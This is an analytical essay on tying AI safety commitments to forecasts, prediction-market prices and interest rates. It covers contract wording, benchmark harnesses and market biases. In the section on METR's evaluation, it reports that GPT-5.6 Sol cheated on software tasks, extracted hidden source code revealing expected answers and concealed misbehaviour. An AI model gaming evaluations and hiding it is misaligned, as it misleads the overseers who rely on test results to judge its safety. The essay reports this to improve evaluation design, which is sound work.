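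A spring 2026 survey gave a clearer test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimates a model's "80% time horizon", the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. That put the record less than half an hour below both medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

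Superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI since 2022. In the spring survey, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years sooner than experts did. Since the panel's first survey, they had also revised their view of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts had. But in the late 2025 survey, when the two groups disagreed on questions about AI research, experts still tended to predict more progress. A developer therefore can't assume that either group will always give the earlier warning.

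Individual forecasters, like panels, can underestimate AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster reviews her own January predictions. By early March, her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon looked clearly too low. By the summer, she had decided she was also wrong to say AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though on a closer look she found that case more ambiguous.

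The panel's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more distant. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they did, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, though this is only approximate because both numbers are medians of separate answers. A 20% trigger would be about to fire if its deadline were 2039, but not if it were 2035.

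With this wording, people have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks her colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2050. Similar wording drew criticism in the panel's first survey, which asked what share of panelists would describe progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI. Other critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as someone who sees a 30% chance that everyone will. The Forecasting Research Institute then revised its report, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

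### Metaculus and the receding date

In August 2025 the Metaculus community's median date for the first "weakly general" AI was April 2027. By late July 2026, with about 1,800 people forecasting, it had slipped 16 months to August 2028. During that time, AI systems were passing benchmarks sooner than the institute's experts expected.

Part of this shift would have happened even if forecasters hadn't changed their minds. If an event has the same chance of happening each month and doesn't happen, its median date moves back by one month each month. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months. The other five came from forecasters putting the milestone further away, at about 25 months instead of 20. Assuming a constant monthly chance, the probability of reaching it within a year fell from about 34% to 28%. A developer that required safeguards whenever this probability was above 30% would have had them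 on in August 2025 and off the following July.

The question's criteria are one possible reason. Metaculus requires a single system to pass a chatbot test modelled on the Loebner Prize, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and explore the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from its screen images. The Loebner Prize stopped running years ago. A model might have all four abilities without anyone putting it through the tests, so a sensible forecaster would add time for somebody to get round to it. (Metaculus has a harder question, on a system that must also assemble a model car, for which the date in July was October 2032.)

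Slow updating could produce the same pattern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier during 2026. If many Metaculus users made the first revision but hadn't yet made the second, the community date would still look too late in July.

I think the resolution criteria explain more of it. AI companies are eager to publish results from the tests on which experts underestimated scores, but no company gains much from entering its model in a defunct chatbot contest. Two readings a year apart aren't enough to confirm this explanation. It could be tested by asking the same forecasters when a model will have the abilities and, separately, when the question will resolve.

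### What traders bet on

The largest AI contracts are about competition. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports that traders on Kalshi had spent over $8.7 million by 14 August on which company would have the best AI at the end of the year. They gave Anthropic's Claude a 66% chance, ChatGPT 14.5% and xAI's Grok 9.4%. Kalshi settles the contract from LM Arena, a public ranking. Visitors to LM Arena see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a strength for each AI. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is

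*a* / (*a* + *b*)

A model with a strength of 3 has a 75% chance of beating a model with a strength of 1, and the chance is the same for strengths of 300 and 100. If every model became a hundred times stronger, the ranking and the contract's price would stay the same. A developer therefore can't use the price to tell whether AI is becoming dangerous.

Contracts on AGI attract far less money. Polymarket's 2026 version had drawn about $78,000 from 504 traders by about mid-2026, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. That is less than a hundredth of what Kalshi's traders put into the "best AI" contract. The 2025 version had a volume of $358,000 and ended at a tenth of a cent, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*. By comparison, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a volume of about $319,000.

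A developer would learn most from contracts on a specific ability, but these can have even less trading. Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, listed a contract on whether GPT-6 Astra would reach a stated score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. In mid-August its price was 24 cents, unchanged from the previous day, and the site showed no recent trades. The price may have reflected one person's opinion from days earlier.

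Traders did better on Astra's release date. In July they gave a 78% chance that OpenAI would release it by 30 September. OpenAI issued a security warning on 7 August, which slowed the release. By 19 August the traders' estimate had fallen to 72%, and they gave a 59% chance of release by 15 September, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026). OpenAI began rolling it out to a limited group of customers on 3 September. The traders were right to lower their estimate only slightly after the warning, though one release is weak evidence of their general accuracy.

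Prediction markets did much worse when only people in the boardroom knew the decision, even with heavy trading. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%*, reports that traders gave Huang an 11% chance of returning as Nvidia's chief executive on a Sunday night in November, hours before he did. Trading across three related contracts had exceeded $11 million, but the odds flipped only after Nvidia's announcement.

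Prices can nonetheless be hard to beat over many questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench's market questions, on which forecasters see the current price before they answer. Of the 527 forecasters on the test by 11 August, almost all of them AI systems, 442 did worse than they would have by repeating the price. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, although the superforecaster median and one AI system came close. The result gives some reason to defer to an actively traded market, but hardly applies to an AGI contract with about $9,000 of liquidity.

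### AGI prices and the claims for Astra

Solflare's undated listing *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows Kalshi contracts at 15 cents for "before 2027", 26 cents for "before 2028" and 44 cents for "before 2030". At these prices, a 20% trigger would fire if it used the 2028 or 2030 deadline, but not if it used 2027.

Kalshi traders put the chance at 44% before 2030, and the panel's answers imply 20% by 2039. The two groups were forecasting different events, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the traders are more optimistic about AI. Kalshi's contract pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. For the survey, the panel has to agree that an AI system meets a strict definition, which also limits the system's cost to five times that of human labour. OpenAI could make the announcement many years before the panel agreed, or never make it.

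Astra showed how loosely people use the term "AGI". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again* reports that both Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believe AGI is already here. Polymarket's contract pays if "an official representative" of OpenAI announces that the company has created AGI, so Brockman's remark comes close to meeting the rule. Most of the risk in holding such a contract may come from how executives word their statements.

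Investors seem to have reacted to Astra for reasons that had little to do with AGI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that on the first trading day after Huang's claim, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, gained 2%, and Nvidia fell 2%. The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were buying shares in the companies most dependent on OpenAI because Astra had put it back in the lead, and selling Nvidia to pay for them. If he is right, investors were judging which company is ahead, which is also the subject of the most popular contract on Kalshi.

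### Inferring expectations from interest rates

In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed avoiding such problems by looking at real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates, which governments pay on inflation-protected bonds. The bond market is enormous, and using its rates doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as AGI. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI for decades.

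The argument rests on why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to put money aside now, so borrowers have to offer her a higher rate. If she expects AI to kill everyone, she has little reason to save either. In a standard simplified form, the real interest rate is

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. Wonderful AI raises *g* and catastrophic AI raises *δ*, so either expectation should push rates up.

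Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real interest rates. He told Roytburg that real rates would be near 10% if investors believed AI executives who talk of 10% growth. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Astra added little to that rise. Halperin attributes some of it to spending on data centres, which he doesn't regard as a sign that investors expect explosive growth.

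Halperin also cites a paper by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average around major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. He suggests that investors had hoped for more from the models.

Fear of AI could also explain falling yields. Halperin himself says it could make investors sell shares and buy Treasuries, which would push Treasury yields down. Workers who worry about losing their jobs may also save more. So an alarming AI model could raise rates through one channel and lower them through another, and the simple formula includes only the first. If most of the gains from AI go to a few shareholders, ordinary savers may not expect to get richer.

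Another objection is that a well-informed investor may be unable to correct the price. Suppose she expects AGI in 2035 and bets on higher rates by selling long-term bonds. She could lose money for years before other investors agree with her, and if she expects extinction, she would not expect to live to enjoy the winnings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument holds only if investors with a great deal of money take the possibility of AGI seriously well before it arrives.

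Even if the formula is right, rates are too blunt for a trigger. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that AI will add eight points to annual growth from ten years' time onwards. Over the life of a 30-year bond, this raises expected growth by an average of

0.1 × 8 × 20/30 ≈ 0.5 points

so the bond's yield should rise by about half a point at most. At a 20% chance it would rise by about one point. Both are small compared with the movement since 2021, which had several causes. Low rates are decent evidence that investors don't regard explosive growth as nearly certain, but nobody could tell from them whether the probability had crossed 20%. They are also silent about dangers that don't affect growth. A model that could break into any bank might do great harm without making anyone expect to be richer.

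### Would a trigger have fired in time?

An ideal back-test would use each source's probability 12, 6 and 3 months before a milestone. The 2022 tournament and each panel survey provide only one reading apiece, and the tournament's is from the end of October 2022. These readings can at least show what a developer relying on them would have done. In the table, "fires" means that the probability had reached the threshold.

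| Milestone | Forecast used | 20% trigger | 50% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 2022 tournament | Fires for experts only | Doesn't fire |
| MMLU score | 2022 tournament | Fires for experts only | Doesn't fire |
| QuALITY score | 2022 tournament | Fires for both groups | Doesn't fire |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2022 tournament | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
| Three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026 | Panel, spring 2026 | Fires for both groups | Fires for both groups |
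| Astra's release by 30 September 2026 | Traders, July 2026 | Fires | Fires |

A 50% trigger would have missed all four results from the tournament. A 20% trigger would have caught three of them if the developer had used the experts' forecasts, but only one if it had used the superforecasters', whose probability for that result was a tenth of a percentage point above the threshold. Even those warnings may have left little time to act, because OpenAI published GPT-4, with a large jump on MMLU, less than five months after the tournament's forecasts closed.

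The Olympiad result came almost three years after the forecasts, so people had plenty of time to change their minds. A developer that needed a year to prepare would have had to see the probability rise from 2% or 9% to its threshold by July 2024. A one-off tournament could not have shown that rise, because forecasters stop updating their estimates when it ends.

The software-task forecast would have correctly triggered a commitment, but it would have been nearly useless because the milestone arrived 18 days after the survey opened. Both medians were above three hours, so the typical expert and the typical superforecaster thought AI was at least as likely as not to reach three hours by the end of the year. A developer that treated the forecast as a deadline would have planned on having eight months. Traders gave five to nine weeks' warning of Astra's release, enough time to finish a safety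 review but not to rebuild a company's security.

Mathematics offers an example of the opposite problem. In the August and September 2025 survey described in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is high enough to set off either trigger. A year later, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, on the equations of fluid motion. But the forecast had given readers no particular reason to prepare for 2026. To be useful for planning, the question would need several deadlines, each with its own probability.

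That claim is also disputed. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says Its AI Just Solved a 90-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of using an unpublished approach he had developed with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Even if he is right, AI may have helped enough for the panel's question to resolve as "yes", provided the proof holds.

The back-test is biased towards low thresholds because every milestone in the table happened. A trigger set at 1% would have caught all six, but it would also have fired for many things that never happened. Experts can expect too much of a technology, as they did in their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture. To count false alarms, a developer would need to include AI milestones that failed to arrive on time, and to collect the forecasts before knowing which ones those would be.

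## Writing a question that a safety commitment can rest on

A developer that ties safeguards to a forecast must first choose which event to forecast. It could be a capability (a model can do something dangerous), an announcement (a company says it has such a model), an incident (a model does something it shouldn't) or a harm (people die or lose money). In the table, lead time means the time between the event and serious damage, and a good forecast adds warning time before the event.

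| Event | Closeness to the danger | Ease of settling | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, such as completing month-long research projects | Close, though a capable model may never do harm | Moderate. Somebody has to run a test, and the scoring rules can decide the result. | Possibly months |
| Announcement, such as a claim to have built AGI | Loose | Looks easy, but depends on the wording | Unpredictable, because the company chooses the date |
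| Incident, such as a model breaking into another company's network | Very close | Moderate. Someone has to notice the incident and disclose it. | Short, though a small incident may precede a large one |
| Harm, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills many people | It is the danger | Hard. Investigators have to work out what AI contributed. | None |

A question about whether a company has announced something can be hard to settle, even though the evidence is a public statement. The remark about AGI by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, only came close to meeting the rule in Polymarket's contract. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he gave it as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. One trader could argue that a statement by a company's president is official, and another that a personal belief isn't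 an announcement, but Astra is equally dangerous either way. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* classifies the contract as having several sources of evidence and no rule for choosing between them.

Incident questions would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's capability rating missed. Their weakness is that a company may disclose an incident after the question's deadline. Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May 2026 and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that a contract on whether Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May settled as "no", although the sale had happened in time. An AI company that discovered a break-in in December and reported it in January could cause the same dispute over a contract with a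 year-end deadline. The contract therefore has to state whether the incident itself or its disclosure must happen by the deadline.

Even with Abaluck's five-part specification, the AI's contribution to a harm is hard to judge. A capability question is probably the best basis for a trigger, because it leaves time to act and a tester can check the answer. Adding an incident question would cover some of what capability tests miss.

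### Four tests of a contract

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay by Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (Empiricrafting, 2026), sets four requirements for a workable contract. The requirements are meant mainly for contracts on jobs and wages, but they apply equally well to safety.

The first is verifiability, meaning that people can check the outcome objectively. Their example of a failure is a contract on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030, since nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. A contract on whether the official employment figure for an occupation will fall below a stated number passes, because the government publishes that figure.

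Stability requires someone to keep publishing the data and measuring it the same way until the contract ends. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh say that anything dependent on one company's voluntary disclosure fails this requirement. Many AI milestones depend on such disclosure. Others depend on a single small organisation that may have to change its test because models have become too capable for it.

Third, the question must be hard to game. A trader with a few million dollars could distort the sales of one product but not national employment in a large occupation. A developer can cheaply affect its own benchmark score by choosing when to submit a model and what software to run it with, or by not submitting it at all.

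The last requirement is attention, because a price means little if nobody cares enough to trade. According to Struct's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?*, a contract on very hard mathematics problems had attracted 189 traders and about $58,000 in volume. By comparison, Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* reports that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh propose that AI companies, other large technology firms and philanthropists pay traders to post competitive offers on neglected contracts, but they don't know how much this would cost.

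Official employment figures pass the first three tests easily, but they are a poor basis for a safety trigger. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its detailed occupational estimates once a year, and an AI model could become dangerous long before it affected those estimates. A safety question has to use less stable data to get an earlier warning, so its rules need to cover more ways the data could change.

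### Three scores that depended on the rules

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one omitted rule can matter. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore reported three estimates:

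| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Contract on "24 hours or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

METR did not regard any of the three estimates for Sol as robust. Manifold's contract *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* divides the possible answers into ranges and has no rule on cheating. Sol's standard estimate falls in the range from 8 to 12 hours, and the other two fall in the top range, 24 hours or more. The contract uses the highest figure for any model, so a higher result for another model could replace the standard estimate. Either of the other two estimates would settle the contract in the top range, whatever other models scored.

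Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter also uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

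Struct lists an earlier contract on ARC-AGI-2 that paid if any team scored 85% on the private questions and ARC Prize confirmed the score. The rules specified the test set and the verifier but not the harness. Suppose a contract on ARC-AGI-3 also left the harness unspecified and required 85% on the semi-private questions, the set ARC Prize used for Astra. ARC Prize has published two scores for Astra on that set. Under one, the contract would resolve to yes, and under the other, to no.

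Many contracts allow a "consensus of credible reporting" as a fallback, but that would not have helped much here. TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses, an omission TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A judge who counted headlines would probably have chosen the higher score.

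The FrontierMath test itself changed. Polymarket's *OpenAI GPT score on FrontierMath Benchmark by June 30?* covered the benchmark's first three tiers of difficulty. In May 2026 traders gave an OpenAI model a 59% chance of reaching a score of 60% by the deadline and a 24% chance of reaching 70%. The leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had a score of 52.4% on 13 May, according to another Polymarket listing.

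Two days before that, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If the official answers to a third of them were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 67%, so no one could have reached the contract's 70% threshold by solving the problems correctly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a corrected version on 12 June, 18 days before the deadline, with 123 problems changed and five removed in the first three tiers.

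The correction raised scores generally but left the rankings much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It would therefore have had little effect on a contract about which company was ahead. But a contract on a score could pay out without any model improving, because Polymarket's rules named Epoch's leaderboard but not a version. Epoch also rescored only some models at first and promised to rescore OpenAI's Pro models later, so the outcome could have depended on how quickly it ran them.

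### Who decides when traders disagree

On Manifold, a play-money exchange, users write and settle the contracts. One contract was titled *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* In April 2026, somebody reported scoring about 80% on the public puzzles with a simple harness around an existing model, and the contract's creator realised that the rules didn't cover third-party harnesses. One trader replied that nobody could define them objectively, and others wanted to accept whatever appeared on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The creator leaned towards excluding third-party harnesses, but admitted having argued the opposite about an earlier contract. Astra later scored above 50% on both of ARC Prize's harnesses, so the choice between those two didn't affect this contract.

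Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* pays if ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, finds that a model has matched or beaten its human baseline. The baseline was originally the second-best human performance on each level. ARC Prize changed it after trading had begun, and at least one trader sold because of the change. The baseline is now the median number of moves among people who finished a level. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than that on 96% of levels and surpassed human parity in efficiency. But if the baseline still corresponds to a score of 100%, Astra's best score was 0.1 percentage points too low.

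Polymarket handles disputes through UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the outcome. Traders can challenge a proposed settlement twice before it goes to a vote. Polymarket says about 0.2% of its markets reached that stage over twelve months. The Defiant cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found the ten largest accounts cast more than half of the votes in most disputed markets. In the Strategy dispute, 98.6% of the voting power favoured "no".

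In the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed words but did not audibly sing. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, the law firm Steptoe reports. Kalshi, which settles its own contracts, found the evidence unclear under its rules and settled at the last traded prices, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no", according to X107.5's *Cardi B Halftime Show Appearance Sparks Legal Battle Over Prediction Settlements* (2026). Two developers with identical safety commitments could likewise get different results from the same event if they used different exchanges.

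A developer with a market trigger may never need the exchange's verdict, because the trigger depends on the price before the event. But traders have to predict that verdict, so an unreliable judge distorts the price from the start. As a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* argues, prices then mix the chance of the event with guesses about the ruling. If the event has probability *e*, the judge says "yes" with probability *h* when it happens and with probability *f* when it doesn't, the price should be about

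*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose *e* is 45%, *h* is 80% and *f* is 5%. The price is then about 39 cents, so a trigger set at 40% does not fire even though *e* is above the threshold.

### From a vague draft to a usable one

Suppose a developer wants to forecast whether "AI can automate AI research by 2028." Researchers could argue for years about whether that had happened. The right-hand column below gives a version of the claim that a tester could settle. The projects in it are hypothetical, and METR would have to agree to run them.

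| Left open in the vague draft | Usable wording |
|---|---|
| What counts as automating research | One AI system completes at least 80% of a secret set of 50 unpublished AI research projects. Each took a skilled researcher two to four weeks. |
| Which systems count | Any system that the developer sells or uses internally. The developer gives the tester its most capable one every three months. |
| Software and spending | The system may use any software that the developer uses in its own research. It gets one submission per project and may spend no more than a researcher would earn for the same work. |
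| Who tests | METR. It can publish the result without the developer's approval. |
| The date | A test counts if it ends by 31 December 2028 and METR publishes the result by 31 March 2029. |
| Cheating | A project counts as failed if the system exploits a flaw in the test or breaks the project's rules. METR's published report lists every such case. |
| Errors in the projects | METR may correct or remove faulty projects before it publishes a result. The 80% applies to those that remain. If fewer than 40 remain, the rule on withdrawal applies. |
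| Withdrawal of the test | A second tester, whom the contract names before trading starts, takes over with a comparable set. If neither tester publishes a valid result, the exchange cancels the contract and returns everyone's money. |

The new question is narrower than the old one. A system could complete assigned projects without being able to choose worthwhile ones, so a "yes" would not prove that it could replace a research department. But resolving the new question does not require estimating how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, whereas applying Anthropic's threshold does.

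METR's existing time horizon has the advantage of a history, but METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and the Sol estimates show how uncertain the results become beyond that range. A METR staff member polled about a dozen colleagues and posted the averages under Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*. On average, the colleagues gave a 68% chance that the record would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, provided that METR still reported a comparable figure, but only about a 60% chance that the question would have a clear answer.

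Those two numbers also show why the rule on withdrawal matters. If a missing measurement counts as "no", the chance of a "yes" is roughly

0.60 × 0.68 ≈ 41%

If the exchange cancels the contract and returns the money, traders can ignore that possibility and the price should be near 68 cents. A 50% trigger would fire under this rule but not under the first. Under the first rule, growing doubts about the test would lower the price even if the models were becoming more dangerous. Cancellation avoids this problem, but the developer then needs a backup forecast.

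Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a good example of several of the other rules. It accepts a successor to METR's test if the difficulty is comparable. It limits spending to what a human would cost and doesn't allow a system to submit many answers and keep the best. Scores must be reduced if a model has seen the answers in training. The rules also cover models released in 2026 but evaluated later.

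Allowing the developer's own software is more controversial. ARC Prize has good reason to compare models through a neutral interface, but a safety commitment concerns what a model can do when people use it with its developer's best tools. Astra's 99.9% is therefore the more relevant score for a commitment.

Counting cheating as failure prevents a model from raising its score by cheating, but the resulting score can mislead a safety team. Sol gets its lowest estimate under that rule, and METR also observed it concealing misbehaviour. A model that cheats and conceals misbehaviour may need stricter safeguards than an honest one with the same score. The contract can still use the standard rule if the developer separately promises to investigate whenever a model cheats and counting it differently would have changed the answer.

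Even with precise wording, the result depends partly on luck. A system that would complete 75% of such projects on average has about a one-in-four chance of completing at least 40 out of 50, and repeated tests give it more chances to reach that threshold. A larger set of projects would reduce the problem but take many more weeks of researchers' time. The developer's promised safeguards may also prevent the event being forecast. To account for this, a contract could apply only if the developer takes no action.

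### Keeping the developer out of the judge's chair

A developer may have reason to want either a higher or a lower benchmark score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it was. OpenAI had a technical case and a commercial reason to want the higher score. If that score had obliged it to delay a product, it would have had a reason to defend the official harness instead. The drafters should therefore specify the harness before anyone knows which score will suit the developer.

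Funding and access create less visible conflicts. Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, yet traders have bet on OpenAI's scores on the benchmark. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published post. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluation like that can inform a developer's decisions, but a public commitment needs a tester who can publish a "yes" over the developer's objections.

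The developer needs some part in the process because it has the unreleased models, and its engineers know which tests those models have learned to exploit. A reasonable arrangement would let it comment publicly on a draft, while outsiders choose the final wording and freeze it before trading opens. It could pay for testing in advance, through a fund that it can't withdraw from after a bad result. The same precaution would suit the subsidies that Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh want AI companies to provide, since a company that could stop paying could let trading in its own trigger market dwindle.

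Somebody still has to rule on cases that the wording doesn't cover. The contract on METR's doubling time gives the final decision to Eli Lifland, who publishes his own forecasts of AI progress. A named expert can decide quickly and has a reputation to protect, but he may want his published forecasts to look right. A panel of three people with no bets on the contract and no income from the developer would be safer for a commitment that could delay a major release. The panel should publish its reasons and state in advance which questions it will refuse to reopen.

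Language models could do some of this work cheaply. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested single models and groups of models on 1,189 contracts that had already settled. Kota notes that a single model reaches meaningful accuracy but cannot correct its own mistakes. On a contract about AI capabilities, the model acting as judge might also be made by the company whose safeguards depend on the ruling. A model could collect the evidence and check the dates while the panel makes the decision.

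## Telling whether a market price is a trustworthy probability

Even a perfectly worded contract can trade at a misleading price, because people trade for reasons other than the chance of the event. They may have better uses for their money, enjoy a gamble at long odds, want insurance, or want to influence whoever is watching the price. Most of these motives have a known effect on the price, so a developer can often tell whether the price is probably too high or too low.

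### Money tied up until settlement

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI system shuts down a national power grid within four years, and it trades at 12 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 3% could buy the opposite contract for 88 cents and expect 97 cents back. But if she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the same 88 cents would grow to $1.03 over the four years, so she doesn't make the trade that would push the price down.

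Call the price *p*, her belief *q*, the yearly return elsewhere *r* and the years to settlement *T*. Betting against the event beats the alternative only if

*p* > 1 − (1 − *q*) / (1 + *r*)ᵀ

Money invested at 4% for four years grows by a factor of 1.17. For a trader who believes the event has a 3% chance, a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen is therefore worth 0.97 / 1.17, or about 83 cents today, so she gains by betting against the event only when the market price is above about 17 cents. Even someone certain that the event won't happen should wait for a price above 14.5 cents. The trader who believes 3% would bet on the event only at a price below 2.6 cents. Between 2.6 and 17 cents she has no reason to trade, so a few enthusiasts can hold the price at 15 cents without her correcting them.

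Near $1 the error reverses, because betting on the event then ties up more money than betting against it. Antweiler's 2012 model, which Maresca extends, therefore predicts that long waits pull prices towards 50 cents. The effect also distorts moderate probabilities. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% won't bet against a four-year contract until its price passes 40 cents, so a 40% trigger could fire when most people with money to invest thought the chance was 30%.

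The distortion also shrinks as the deadline approaches. For the trader who believes the probability is 3%, the price at which she starts to sell falls from 17 cents to about 10 with two years left and 7 with one. A developer might take the fall from 17 cents to 7 for good news, even though no trader had changed their estimate.

Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and paid 3.25% in early 2026, while Polymarket began in September 2025 and paid 4%. If the price stays steady, 4% interest lowers the trader's cut-off from 17 cents to 3, and 3.25% lowers it to about 6. But the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader whose contract loses value earns less. And a trader who would otherwise buy shares, expecting a return of 10% a year, would still hold off until about 25 cents.

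It is unclear how large the error is in practice. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 markets on the old exchange Intrade and found that, more than 100 days before settlement, prices near 20 and 80 cents were wrong by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Maresca ran 400 simulated markets, each with ten language models as traders, and varied the time to settlement and the interest paid. Moving settlement from four days to two years raised the average error by only 0.72 points, whereas an extension of Antweiler's model predicted about 6. Paying interest removed 83% of that increase.

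Maresca suggests that the older estimates mixed the effect of tied-up money with that of ordinary uncertainty about distant events. However, his traders had all seen a good sample of evidence about the true probability, so his markets lacked the enthusiasts who would keep a price high. His result on participation may matter more, because prices are harder to manipulate when traders put more money into the market. With a two-year wait, his traders kept 17% of their wealth in the contracts when they earned no interest and 62% when they did.

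### Long shots

Small probabilities can be overpriced even when settlement is only days away. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi prices from the last ten days of trading. People who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. A 60% loss means that 5-cent contracts paid off only about 2% of the time. Gamblers on horse races have shown the same pattern for decades, and economists call it the favourite-longshot bias.

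Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce it with traders who disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. A preference for exciting outcomes may add to it. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no". Contracts on AI milestones are prone to the same mistake, since "yes" is the outcome that makes the news.

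On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the favorite-longshot bias depend on how researchers weight the data. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades. When every contract counted equally, purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3%. A question such as "who will win the election?" may have dozens of contracts, one per candidate, and giving each question equal weight turned the loss into a gain of 4.1%. Weighting by money spent gave a loss of 19%, but the margin of error included zero.

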